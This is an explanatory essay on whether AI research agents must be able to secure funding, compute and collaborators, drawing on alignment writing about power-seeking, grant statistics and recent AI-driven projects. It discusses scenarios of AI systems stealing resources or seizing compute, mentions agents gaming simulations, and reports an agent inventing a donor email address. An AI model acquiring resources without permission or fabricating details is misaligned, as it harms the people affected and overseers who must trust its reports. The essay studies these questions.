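# Whether research and engineering agents must secure their own funding, compute and collaborators

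## The argument and the terms it uses

Resource acquisition means getting money, compute, materials, labour or access that one did not already have. Compute is processing time on computer chips, which most users rent or receive as an allotment. Anyone who runs a scientific or engineering project has to acquire some resources. The subject now extends to artificial intelligence because companies are building agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out themselves. An AI scientist is an agent that forms hypotheses, plans and runs experiments, and interprets the results with little human intervention. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have long worried about machines that are good at gathering resources. Their writing also provides a basis for the stronger claim that an AI able to carry a hard project from start to finish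 must already be good at gathering resources, so nobody can have such an AI without the skill that worries these researchers.

A group with a fairly modest project might want to know whether a new solid electrolyte, the layer that carries lithium ions between a battery's two electrodes, still works after a thousand charges. Before it can measure anything, the group needs very pure lithium salts, a furnace, and a glovebox (a sealed cabinet full of argon, since many of these materials spoil in air). It also needs a cycler, which charges and discharges test cells for weeks; compute for simulations to identify which compositions are worth making; and a few days at a synchrotron, a very bright X-ray source, to see how the crystal changes with use. It needs a technician who has built such cells before, a safety officer's signature, and money for nearly all of the above. A well-equipped university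 laboratory has some of these resources in the building, but the rest belong to other people who have other uses for them.

The argument about agents starts from lists like that one:

1. Hard, valuable projects need resources that other people hold.
2. An agent that runs such a project end to end must obtain those resources itself.
3. Obtaining them takes real skill.
4. The same skill also works for purposes that nobody approved.

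The conclusion is that developers cannot leave the skill out of a useful agent.

A project is end-to-end when one agent carries out every stage, from choosing the question to delivering the result, and obtaining what the work needs counts as a stage. Premise 2 is therefore true by definition, and the argument depends heavily on what "useful" means in the conclusion. A program that only interprets X-ray patterns is also useful, and it doesn't need to obtain anything from anyone. The argument therefore has force only if the agents people most want are the ones that run the whole project. Premise 4, unlike the other three, explains why the conclusion should concern anyone. It assumes carry-over, meaning that an ability learned or used for one purpose is available for another.

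### Where the argument comes from

The closest thing to a source is Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased and partly fictionalised dialogue with John Wentworth, another writer on alignment. Wentworth asks Arnold to imagine a list of every possible plan for doing something hard, such as curing cancer or building a moon base, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth says that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most do so in ways unfriendly to human values. He says they also involve "consequentialism", which here means choosing actions for their results and has little to do with the moral theory of the same name.

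That last step relies on counting plans. An instruction like "get whatever the plan needs" is short, while human values are complicated and take many bits of information to specify. Each further bit halves the share of plans that match, so a requirement only twenty bits long would leave about one plan in a million. Nobody knows how long the real requirement is. The argument also assumes that plans are drawn at random, whereas an AI trained on human writing would mostly produce the sort of plan that humans write down, which for battery research is a grant application. Arnold does consider training a system to give only reasonable-seeming plans, but is unsure whether this would make things better or worse, because the system might learn to produce plans that merely look acceptable.

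Wentworth's list contains no agent, a point Wentworth insists on. If someone asked an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer, Arnold supposes that the plan would probably still involve somebody acquiring power in an unfriendly way, and Wentworth agrees. Arnold doubts that a careful person reading such plans could always tell which were bad, and thinks the reader would have to get through a great many before reaching a good one. An optimist might instead picture a hundred plans, about half of them reasonable, and a reader who throws out the bad ones.

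The oracle is an awkward case for the question of skill. Premise 2 does not apply to it, because it does not sign anything or pay anyone. But a workable plan for the battery project has to include whom to ask for the money and what is likely to persuade them, so an oracle that can write one already has much of the know-how, even if a person makes the telephone calls.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, took the point further in a comment under the dialogue. Soares argued that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. A biologist's plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, and another for how the biologist would rethink the subject after each surprise. So an oracle can only report that it found no plan, run out of memory and time, return a plan in which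 some reasoning system runs in real time, or ask for fresh observations and give only the next move. The last two bring back something very like an agent. Haggling with a supplier poses the same problem, since each answer changes what to say next.

Soares was less sure about cancer itself, and thought that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might find a cure without any such reasoner. The project would then need somewhat less cleverness but almost as many laboratories, so this concession does little to weaken premise 1.

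In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a superintelligent system told to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people as test subjects. Soares used the example to show how much a stated goal leaves unsaid. The example assumes that the system can steal successfully, so it illustrates what that skill might lead to in bad circumstances but gives no reason to think that a cancer researcher must have it.

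A milder pair of cases is more helpful on premise 4. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a team that asks an AI system for plans to cure Parkinson's disease. The team might well approve of a plan to rent computing resources and search broadly through possible remedies. It might disapprove of a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that would do great damage to the biosphere. Both plans involve acquiring resources, and a system competent enough to arrange the second could presumably arrange the first. Whether a plan is acceptable depends on its scale, the damage it does and whether anyone agreed to it.

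An economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives some support to premise 3. It reworks the thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips ends up turning everything into paperclips. The thought experiment assumes the machine can take resources from others. In the model, the machine has to learn how to do this, just as it has to learn to make paperclips. It learns by spending resources on better methods, which range from inventive ways of trading to violence. Once it reaches a given level of power, it can take everything held by agents with less power. To give the machine a starting point, the model assumes it can take from the weakest agent without spending resources and build up from there.

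This work is theoretical, so it cannot settle how real systems learn. In it, acquiring resources is a separate skill that requires its own training. This is consistent with premise 3's claim that the skill is real, but it also suggests that a developer who never trained for that skill might end up with an agent that is excellent at making paperclips and very bad at getting wire.

### Skill, motive and permission

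Most writing on AI and resources concerns instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they help it get something else, as opposed to final goals, which it wants for their own sake. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with the idea that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning useful for a very wide range of final goals, and lists resources among the usual candidates, along with survival and information. In Tarsney's terms, let *L(t)* be the set of prospects open to an agent in situation *t*, where each prospect is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and let *u(t)* be the expected value, by the agent's own standards, of the best prospect in that set. If *L(t₁)* contains everything in *L(t₂)*, then *u(t₁)* is at least as great as *u(t₂)*, whatever the agent values. For example, an agent with $100,000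 can do anything it could have done with $50,000, because it can leave the rest unspent. But a $50,000 furnace and $50,000 worth of X-ray time each offer prospects that the other doesn't, so which is better depends on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options, and concludes that the idea of instrumental convergence has some truth in it but may predict less than people hoped, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

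All of that is about what an agent would have reason to want. Whether it can get those things and whether it is allowed to try are separate questions. Skill is the ability to acquire resources, motive is the inclination to acquire them, and permission is being allowed to. People often have some of these without the others. A university purchasing officer has the skill and permission to buy a furnace but no personal interest in owning one. A young chemist may want X-ray time and have every right to apply for it, but write bad proposals. An embezzler has the skill and the motive but not the permission.

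In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence slips from the claim that certain things would help many agents to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Degree also matters, since most people pursue some money but very few pursue control of the world. Arguments for catastrophe depend on AI systems resembling those few, and in Thorstad's view the leading defences fail to show that they would.

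Thorstad also put the cancer story to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, asking whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused on moral grounds. A refusal in a chat is fairly weak evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a real project with a deadline. Even if the evidence were strong, it would be about motive rather than skill. The bank example takes the skill for granted, since it supposes that the robbery would succeed.

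Soares warns against the opposite mistake, inferring good motives from high ability. A system clever enough to work out what its makers intended will not necessarily do it. Humans understand that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

European regulators draw a similar three-way division. According to a summary of the European Union's code of practice for AI by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers looking for sources of serious risk must examine a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capability is close to skill, and propensity is close to motive. Affordance, roughly what a model's surroundings make possible for it, matches permission less well, because an agent that holds the laboratory's payment card can spend with it whether or not anybody has allowed the purchase.

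The four-premise argument is about skill, and its conclusion would stand even if every agent were well-meaning and had no bank account. This makes it narrower than the arguments Thorstad criticises, and harder to rebut by pointing to agents' good behaviour. Skill makes motives and limits matter more, because once an agent can raise money and persuade others, people have to rely on its motives or on their own ability to enforce the limits they set. MIRI's researchers mostly tried to make agents' motives safe. One of the eight research topics that Taylor and colleagues proposed was how to build systems with no default incentive to deceive their operators or compete for scarce resources, though such systems might still be very good at competing for them.

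### The five steps of an acquisition

"Skill at getting resources" is too broad to test because acquiring a resource involves several steps that call on different abilities. Someone has to specify the need, find a source, persuade or negotiate, commit by signing or paying, and then receive and check what arrives. Here is how those steps apply to three of the battery group's needs.

| Step | Lithium salt | Time at a synchrotron | A technician for six months |
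|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the need | Purity, water content, quantity | X-ray method, number of hours, cell temperature | Experience of building cells in a glovebox |
| Find a source | Search supplier catalogues | Find a facility with the right instrument and an open call | Ask neighbouring groups, advertise |
| Persuade or negotiate | Perhaps ask for faster delivery | Write a proposal that beats its rivals before a panel | Agree pay, hours and credit for the results |
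| Commit | Place the order and pay | Sign the facility's terms and safety forms | Sign an employment contract |
| Receive and check | Test a sample for water | Calibrate, then confirm that the data are usable | See whether the first few cells give repeatable results |

The hard parts of buying the salt are choosing the right grade and testing it on arrival. Both require knowing that traces of water can ruin the electrolyte. This is chemistry, so an agent that can do the science has most of what it needs to buy the salt well. Writing the synchrotron proposal also takes chemistry, but it requires some idea of what a panel of busy strangers finds convincing, and it is much easier to imagine that ability being used for something else. Commitment takes hardly any skill, since anyone can click a button. It requires money and the legal standing to be bound by the result, so in practice it is mostly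 a question of permission.

So premise 3 is truer of some steps than of others, and the total also depends on what people provide. Supplied resources are money, compute or equipment that people give an agent before or during the work, so that it does not have to obtain them from others. If the group gives its agent a cloud computing account with credit on it, the agent can start a simulation with a few commands, without having to persuade anyone. Without the account, the agent needs money before it can rent anything. Getting that money is another acquisition with the same five steps, and its third step is much harder.

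### Which premise each reply denies

Premise 1 is weakest for projects that hardly touch the outside world. In a comment under Arnold's dialogue, Richard Ngo listed tasks ranging from winning at chess to taking over the galaxy, and said that Wentworth's argument clearly fails for chess and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in pure mathematics. Another commenter guessed in reply that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. A chess game or a proof needs little that other people hold, so one can deny premise 1 for those tasks and still accept it for batteries and most other physical things.

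Drexler (2019) disputes premise 2 in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, where agents are one kind of product and not what drives progress. Since premise 2 holds by definition for end-to-end projects, his claim is in effect that very capable AI need not take that form, in biomedical research or elsewhere. On this view, high-level design work breaks down into distinct tasks that do not look much like an agent's work, and human oversight adds value along the way. People could then supply the salt, the furnace and the money.

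A sceptic about premise 3 can cite the example of the salt. When an agent can buy something from a catalogue with a funded account, much of what the argument calls skill is ordinary technical knowledge and a little form-filling. This objection is weaker for scarcer resources, because getting them usually means convincing a panel or an owner.

One could reject premise 4 by denying that skill at one kind of acquisition carries over to others. A system might learn to write good synchrotron proposals from thousands of examples and be no better at raising money for anything else. A bolder objection, which would also undercut premise 3, is that developers could train systems for research and leave out acquisition altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers hopes of this general kind by arguing that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but lacks the basic ability to drive blue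 ones.

Thorstad's objections to power-seeking are about motive, so they deny none of the four premises. Withholding permission is slightly different, because if an agent may not sign or pay, a person has to do it, and the project is no longer end-to-end. A rule that only humans may make payments is therefore a small part of Drexler's reply, applied at the fourth step.

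## What hard projects need from outside

How scientists spend their working hours gives some support to premise 1, that hard and valuable projects need resources other people hold, because few people would spend weeks asking for money they could do without. For its *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and federal agencies, surveyed principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects. The 13,453 respondents reported that, on average, 42% of their time on federally funded research went to meeting the grants' requirements, such as writing proposals and filing reports, rather than to active research. A repeat of the survey in 2018 found 44%.

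In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's main funder of medical research in its 2012 round. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days to prepare, and the round's 3,727 proposals took an estimated 550 working years in total. The funder supported about one in five proposals.

These figures mostly reflect how a country hands out its research money, so they are a poor measure of what the science itself requires. Some of the 42% goes on progress reports and compliance paperwork, which bring in no new resources. A laboratory with ten years of money from a single patron would need just as many furnaces and technicians as its neighbours, but would write hardly any proposals. Herbert and colleagues also found that applicants who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win, so some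 of that effort seems to be lost to the competition itself. And everyone in the American survey led a federally funded project, which leaves out people who do good work with only a salary and a whiteboard. Looking at what went into particular projects would be a better test of premise 1.

### From chess to the galaxy

In a comment under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Richard Ngo took the dialogue's argument about curing cancer and swapped in other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, founding a ten-trillion-dollar one, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but Ngo rejected it for chess and was willing to concede it for the galaxy. Some difference between the tasks must therefore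 matter, and Ngo asked why training an AI to cure cancer would give us misaligned agents when training one to play chess does not.

Ngo suspected that the answer might have to do with human weaknesses. People need a great deal of agency to cure cancer, but they are also bad at abstract thought, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess. A system much less agentic than a person might outdo them at curing cancer too. Here Ngo treats cancer mainly as a thinking problem. A chess program has everything it needs once the game begins, but a cancer researcher, however clever, still has to find patients.

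Another commenter thought that resources matter even for the easier tasks on the list. The commenter said that someone told to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, instead of learning the game, and that an AI told to write a great poem might also look for resources first. Ngo replied that the interesting case is the first AI able to do a task. A vastly more powerful AI might well hoard computers to make sure it wins a chess game, but we would learn little from that about what winning requires.

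The same commenter conceded that a person with a large enough endowment just solves the problem and does not look elsewhere. Whether a project meets premise 1 therefore depends on whether it needs more than the party running it already has. Each resource has to be checked separately, because a party with plenty of chips may still need patients. The result can also differ between parties, since a lone mathematician may need outside money for a proof that a company with its own data centres could attempt without it.

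### Software, ciphers and proofs

AI systems have already done several things near the lower end of Ngo's list, and some of the costs are public. In one of the less expensive projects, GitHub, a company that hosts programmers' code, used its Copilot agent to rewrite the program that runs Copilot. The result was about 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes it as a rewrite that nobody could have afforded before agents. Jovanović notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, the units of text by which companies meter AI use.

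That figure covers only the computing. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, which are batches of changes that someone has to approve. People reviewed the code, and the company kept releasing new versions throughout. GitHub already had the reviewers, the money and the old program to copy from, so the project needed little from outside the company.

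*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord, along with Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Willison (2026) reports an estimated cost of $165,000 for the Bun rewrite and notes that employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, don't have to pay for their tokens. An outsider with the same idea would have had to find that money first. The Bun team also had a test suite with a million checks, without which nobody could sensibly have accepted a million new lines of code.

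Weakening a digital signature scheme cost about as much. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A group of agents running Claude Mythos Preview worked for about 60 hours and used roughly $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's customer prices. They had access to published papers and mathematical software. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, so its keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security.

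A hard project can also need people to check its results, which the computing bill leaves out. In the same report, the model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, at about the same cost. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on the smallest keys to confirm that it works. The AES attack would require encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody will ever run it, and people had to check the reasoning instead. The model took about a week to find the method. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right, and the staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the claim and write the paper. Anthropic could assign its own employees to this work, but an agent working alone would have had to find people with the right knowledge and get them to spend a month on its idea.

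Checking is easier in mathematics because a computer can verify each step of a proof written in the language Lean, which saves most of that month. Finding the proof can take far more resources, however. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that, under the equations for moving fluids, a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and putting it into Lean took another 17 hours.

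OpenAI's staff, not the agents, decided to devote all that computing to Navier–Stokes and supplied it. The staff had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and decided to try their newest model on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, and the staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the best prospect. They moved agents over from the other problems and, when a better-trained version of the model became available during the run, switched the agents to it.

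The agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems together. Willison estimates that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. At the same price, the roughly 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual costs may be quite different, since it does not pay list price for its own models. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also puts the cost of the computing at millions of dollars, for a problem with a $1 million prize that OpenAI does not intend to claim. The prize could not have repaid a loan of that size. The work needed a sponsor with another reason to pay, and OpenAI paid because it wanted to see how good its model was.

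The Riemann hypothesis is the only item on Ngo's list that someone has since publicly solved. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The timeline in Alpöge's letter, summarised in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting and that Claude then got ahead of him.

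Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing went into the proof. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticizes this omission and argues that computing power was central to the result. The Navier–Stokes figures make that plausible, but it remains a guess without a figure for this proof. It also helps to have an employer that lets people spend on long shots. The proof was not Anthropic's first attempt. In August, the company described how a staff member had told Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

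Williams recalls that Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI that was asked to prove this hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing material to get as much processing power as possible. The real proof came from a person and a model inside a company that already had enormous computing resources. Ngo's guess about the first AI able to prove it has held up well so far. The proof is not evidence either way about Bostrom's scenario, which concerns a far more powerful system with nothing to restrain it.

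### What physical tests cost

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. One example is a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a dangerous kind of scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two candidates after reviewing the literature, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent, picked three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring and also encouraged liver cells to regenerate. The company has an interest in promoting this result, but the tests also required things an agent lacks, namely live human liver cells and people who knew how to keep them alive.

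Turning a promising result in a dish into a treatment is also slow and expensive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market. This is a capitalised cost, which includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the years of waiting. The estimate is about 400 times the list price of the Navier–Stokes run. The paper adds that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computational design and faster laboratory screening.

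Clinical trials need volunteers as well as money. They already run late or close early because too few people join or stay. Better AI could make this worse by producing treatments for narrower groups of patients, which would leave fewer eligible people for each trial. Ethical rules allow doctors to assign patients to treatments at random only when experts are unsure which is better. Some questions about long-term safety take years to answer, whatever the budget.

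Other fields have similar problems. Someone with a new theory in particle physics may need the Large Hadron Collider, the giant accelerator near Geneva, and would be competing for it with everyone else who has a theory. A plant breeder who wants a crop that survives drought has to wait for growing seasons in several climates. Tomašev and colleagues mention batteries too, where some compounds an agent might propose are toxic or liable to explode. The battery group therefore has good reason to need a safety officer's signature.

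Working only on a computer would reduce an AI scientist's need for outside help but not remove it. The agent could search old data for patterns, but such data mainly show correlations, and a treatment has to cause the improvement. It could also run simulations, which already help researchers predict whether a battery electrolyte will be stable. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that simulations are often crude, and that agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well in a simulation without achieving what anybody wanted. They recommend using both methods as filters. An agent that discards 95 bad compounds out of 100 saves a laboratory a great deal of work, but the laboratory must still make the other five.

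Contract research organisations offer a more promising shortcut. These companies carry out one stage of a study for a fee, and biotechnology firms use them a good deal. Together with automated laboratories, they let customers order some experiments much as they would order goods online, with money but no furnace, technician or bench of their own, though only in some fields. Google DeepMind, which is itself investing in automated laboratories, says these laboratories suit only certain kinds of work, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage. It also says many scientists already struggle to get enough time at shared facilities, and it expects the queues to lengthen as agents produce more ideas to test.

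### Agents that bargain

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue from these shortages that an AI scientist working on its own must be able to judge whether the likely value of testing an idea justifies the money and materials. They call this ability cost-awareness. When people use AI as a tool, human experts make that judgment. An AI scientist that can't make it will propose studies that are sound in theory but impossible to carry out. Science already has an economy in which researchers compete for funding, laboratory access and talent. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI scientists to negotiate too, and think agents will need a faster, more formal economy in which humans and AI systems trade with each other.

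The paper describes how the bargaining might work. Suppose an agent needs to analyse records that a hospital cannot legally release. The agent would negotiate a precisely worded task with the hospital, whose own agent would run the analysis inside a secure system and send back only the result. A contract written as software would first check the outside agent's budget, ethical permissions and insurance.

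Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they see it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a register of coded fingerprints of the experiments each institution has run. An agent could learn that someone had already tried its idea, then use part of its budget to find out what happened.

They also propose a market for untested ideas. An agent would register a hypothesis, other agents would bet money or computing credits on whether it would hold up, and a laboratory would buy the right to test it. If the test succeeded, the agent that had the idea would automatically receive a share of the proceeds. An AI scientist with plenty of computing power but no laboratory could therefore get its experiments done by selling its ideas.

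This is a design for AI scientists that people have decided to leave to themselves, and its claim that they must weigh costs and negotiate applies only to them. The two abilities also play different roles in acquiring resources. Knowing that an experiment would cost $40,000 and probably fail is part of specifying what a project needs, and any good scientist can do it. Bargaining with a hospital, like winning over a synchrotron's panel, takes skill at persuading people.

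How much bargaining an agent would have to do depends on how people choose to hand out resources, as the Australian applicants' 550 years did. Tomašev and colleagues point out that peer review already allocates resources. They doubt that such methods are fast enough for agents, but even a slow committee could give laboratory time to an agent that had never bargained with anyone. The agent would still need the laboratory, however its time was allocated. The paper's evidence about drugs, crops and colliders is convincing on this narrower point, which is the one premise 1 makes.

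### Where the premise holds

Almost every project now needs money for computing. Projects differ in what else they need, and in whether more money would be enough to get it.

| Project | Needs besides computing | Would money alone get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Very little | – |
| An attack on a cipher that is too slow to run | Weeks of expert checking | Usually |
| A rewrite of a company's own software | Old code, tests, reviewers | The company has them already |
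| A new battery electrolyte | Salts, furnace, technician, X-ray time, safety approval | Only the first three |
| A new drug | Volunteers, trial sites, regulators' approval, years of follow-up | Only in part |
| A test of a theory in particle physics | Time on one of a few machines | Rarely |
| A company that sells a product | Staff, suppliers, customers | Not the customers |

At a large AI company, the first three projects barely meet premise 1, because the company already has everything they need. For outsiders, the first two can easily meet it. Someone who pays $200 a month for an AI subscription would take more than forty years to spend what the HAWK attack cost. But money is the only thing these outsiders lack, and a single willing sponsor could provide it before the work began. The other four projects need several parties to agree separately, and some of those parties are not selling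 anything.

Ngo's list seems to run roughly from easier to harder, but the table also suggests that this is not the order premise 1 requires. People build billion-dollar companies fairly regularly, while generations of mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet the company needs far more from outsiders than the proof does. One commenter in the thread supposed that a program might reach a billion dollars just by playing the stock market very well, and then ruled this out by requiring the company to make a real product in an established industry with plenty of competitors. Such a company has to win over customers who could buy from someone else, so persuading people is a large part of the project itself.

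Curing cancer falls between the two. Much of the work is biology that an agent could do with a funded account and a contract laboratory. Once it has a drug worth trying, the project depends on patients and regulators, who can refuse. The battery group depends on other people's decisions sooner, but to a lesser extent. A grant would cover the lithium salts, the furnace and the technician's wages, but the group also needs X-ray time, which a panel allocates, and the safety officer's signature, which it can't buy.

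## Raising money

Before applying for a grant, the battery group has to work out what the project will cost and which of those costs a funder might cover. It then looks for an agency with an open call that covers batteries and writes a proposal to fit the call's criteria. Reviewers raise objections, and the group answers them, often by revising a rejected proposal and resubmitting it. If the proposal wins, the university signs the terms and the money arrives in instalments. The group reports how it spent the money, and the funder, unlike the supplier of the lithium salt, also checks up on the group.

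If the group started a company instead, it might hold an investment round, selling shares to several investors at once. The company decides how much money it needs and how large a stake to sell, lists the funds that back battery firms, and sends them a pitch. Investors spend weeks asking about patents, rivals and customers before signing a contract. Afterwards they want regular accounts, and sometimes a seat on the board.

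Language models now do a good deal of the third step, persuasion, for both kinds of money. They draft proposals, adapt them to a funder's criteria and answer investors' questions. They also do some early outreach and a little of the reporting. People still sign the agreements, and in the best-documented cases they also do much of the persuading.

### Proposals with some AI in them

The most useful evidence on success rates comes from two large American universities. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers proposals that scientists there sent to two federal agencies for projects starting between 2021 and 2025. About 1,600 went to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The paper includes rejected proposals, which funders rarely publish. *LLM Signals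 in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) covers 221,425 abstracts from the same two agencies and Britain's main public funder, but they all come from winning proposals, so they can't show whether AI helped anyone win.

Qian and colleagues first estimated AI use in each proposal. They took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had an OpenAI model rewrite them. The originals and the rewrites use certain words at different rates, so the team could compare a newer abstract with both sets to estimate α, the share of the abstract's sentences that a language model had modified. For abstracts from 2023 onwards, α clustered near zero and at roughly 10–15%.

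They then compared each scientist's proposals with the same scientist's other proposals, so that the result would not just reflect stronger scientists using more AI. At the NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of α was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of funding. At the NSF, they found no statistically significant difference.

This is a correlation, and AI may not be the cause. Scientists may rely on AI more when writing up safe follow-up projects, which would have done well anyway. The team also measured only abstracts, so it could not see what AI had contributed to the budget or the choice of experiment. People submitted these proposals under their own names, and in most cases a model seems to have contributed to only a small part of the abstract. The four points are therefore very little evidence of how a panel would treat a proposal that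 an agent had conceived and written alone.

The study gives a hint about how AI might help. Proposals with more AI involvement were closer in content to work that the same agency had recently funded. Smoother wording probably doesn't explain this, because having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed how distinctive they were. The projects themselves seem to have been more conventional. Part of persuading a funder is fitting the proposal to its preferences, and AI may be good at that. But NSF proposals with more AI involvement were also more conventional, and they were no more successful.

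### Funders start counting names

AI also makes it easier to apply many times. In announcing new rules, NIH (2025) cited evidence that AI tools had enabled principal investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. For deadlines from 25 September 2025, the agency accepts no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator. Renewals, revisions and resubmissions count towards the six, while training and conference grants are exempt. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that NIH counts each application towards the year in which its advisory council is due to consider it, so a proposal sent in autumn can count towards the following year's limit.

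Under the same policy, NIH does not regard an application, or a section of one, as the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" it. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says the agency will not consider such applications but lets scientists make limited use of AI to reduce paperwork. NIH has deliberately set no numerical threshold for "substantially", according to Wake Forest University's *Responsible Use of AI in Research and Grant Applications*. If NIH detects AI writing after making an award, it may refuse to cover costs or end the grant, and the case may lead to a misconduct investigation.

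Both rules are still in force, and NIH (2026) added them to its standing Grants Policy Statement in March. In a May reminder, NIH (2026) attributed the cap partly to the growing number of AI-generated applications. Qian and colleagues studied proposals from before the rules took effect, so the four-point advantage may not survive them.

The cap affects few people, since only 1.3% of applicants sent more than six applications in 2024. The total number of applications has kept growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 council, with more still to come; the previous record was 33,640. NIH does not attribute the increase to AI. To keep up, most of its panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications, down from about half, and applicants will get shorter summaries of the panel's views, so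 those who are rejected will have less feedback to use when answering objections.

Applicants for some grants must now get past an AI screen before a person reads their proposal. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes a British call for cybersecurity research in which AI removed half of the applications at this stage.

Under the American cap, the number of proposals an agent can submit depends on how many scientists will put their names to them. An agent might be able to draft 40 respectable proposals, but it would need seven principal investigators to send them all to NIH in the same year. Each investigator would give up a slot they could have used for their own idea, and would take on some risk. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* tells the university's scientists that they must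 certify their applications before submission, and Wake Forest University warns its staff that they become responsible for any error an AI tool introduces when they submit.

### Small donations from strangers

Charity donors ask much less of a fundraiser than a grant panel does. The AI Village, a public experiment, gives AI agents their own computers and a shared chat room, sets them a goal and streams what happens. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes its first attempt at fundraising, in 2025, when four agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The campaign's closing appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, gives the target as $7,000.

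Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the successful work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. But Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot, and the agents spent so much time writing documents and progress trackers that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tried to thank the donors by email to encourage them to give again. It had no addresses for them, so it made one up, and a human had to point out why the email wouldn't send.

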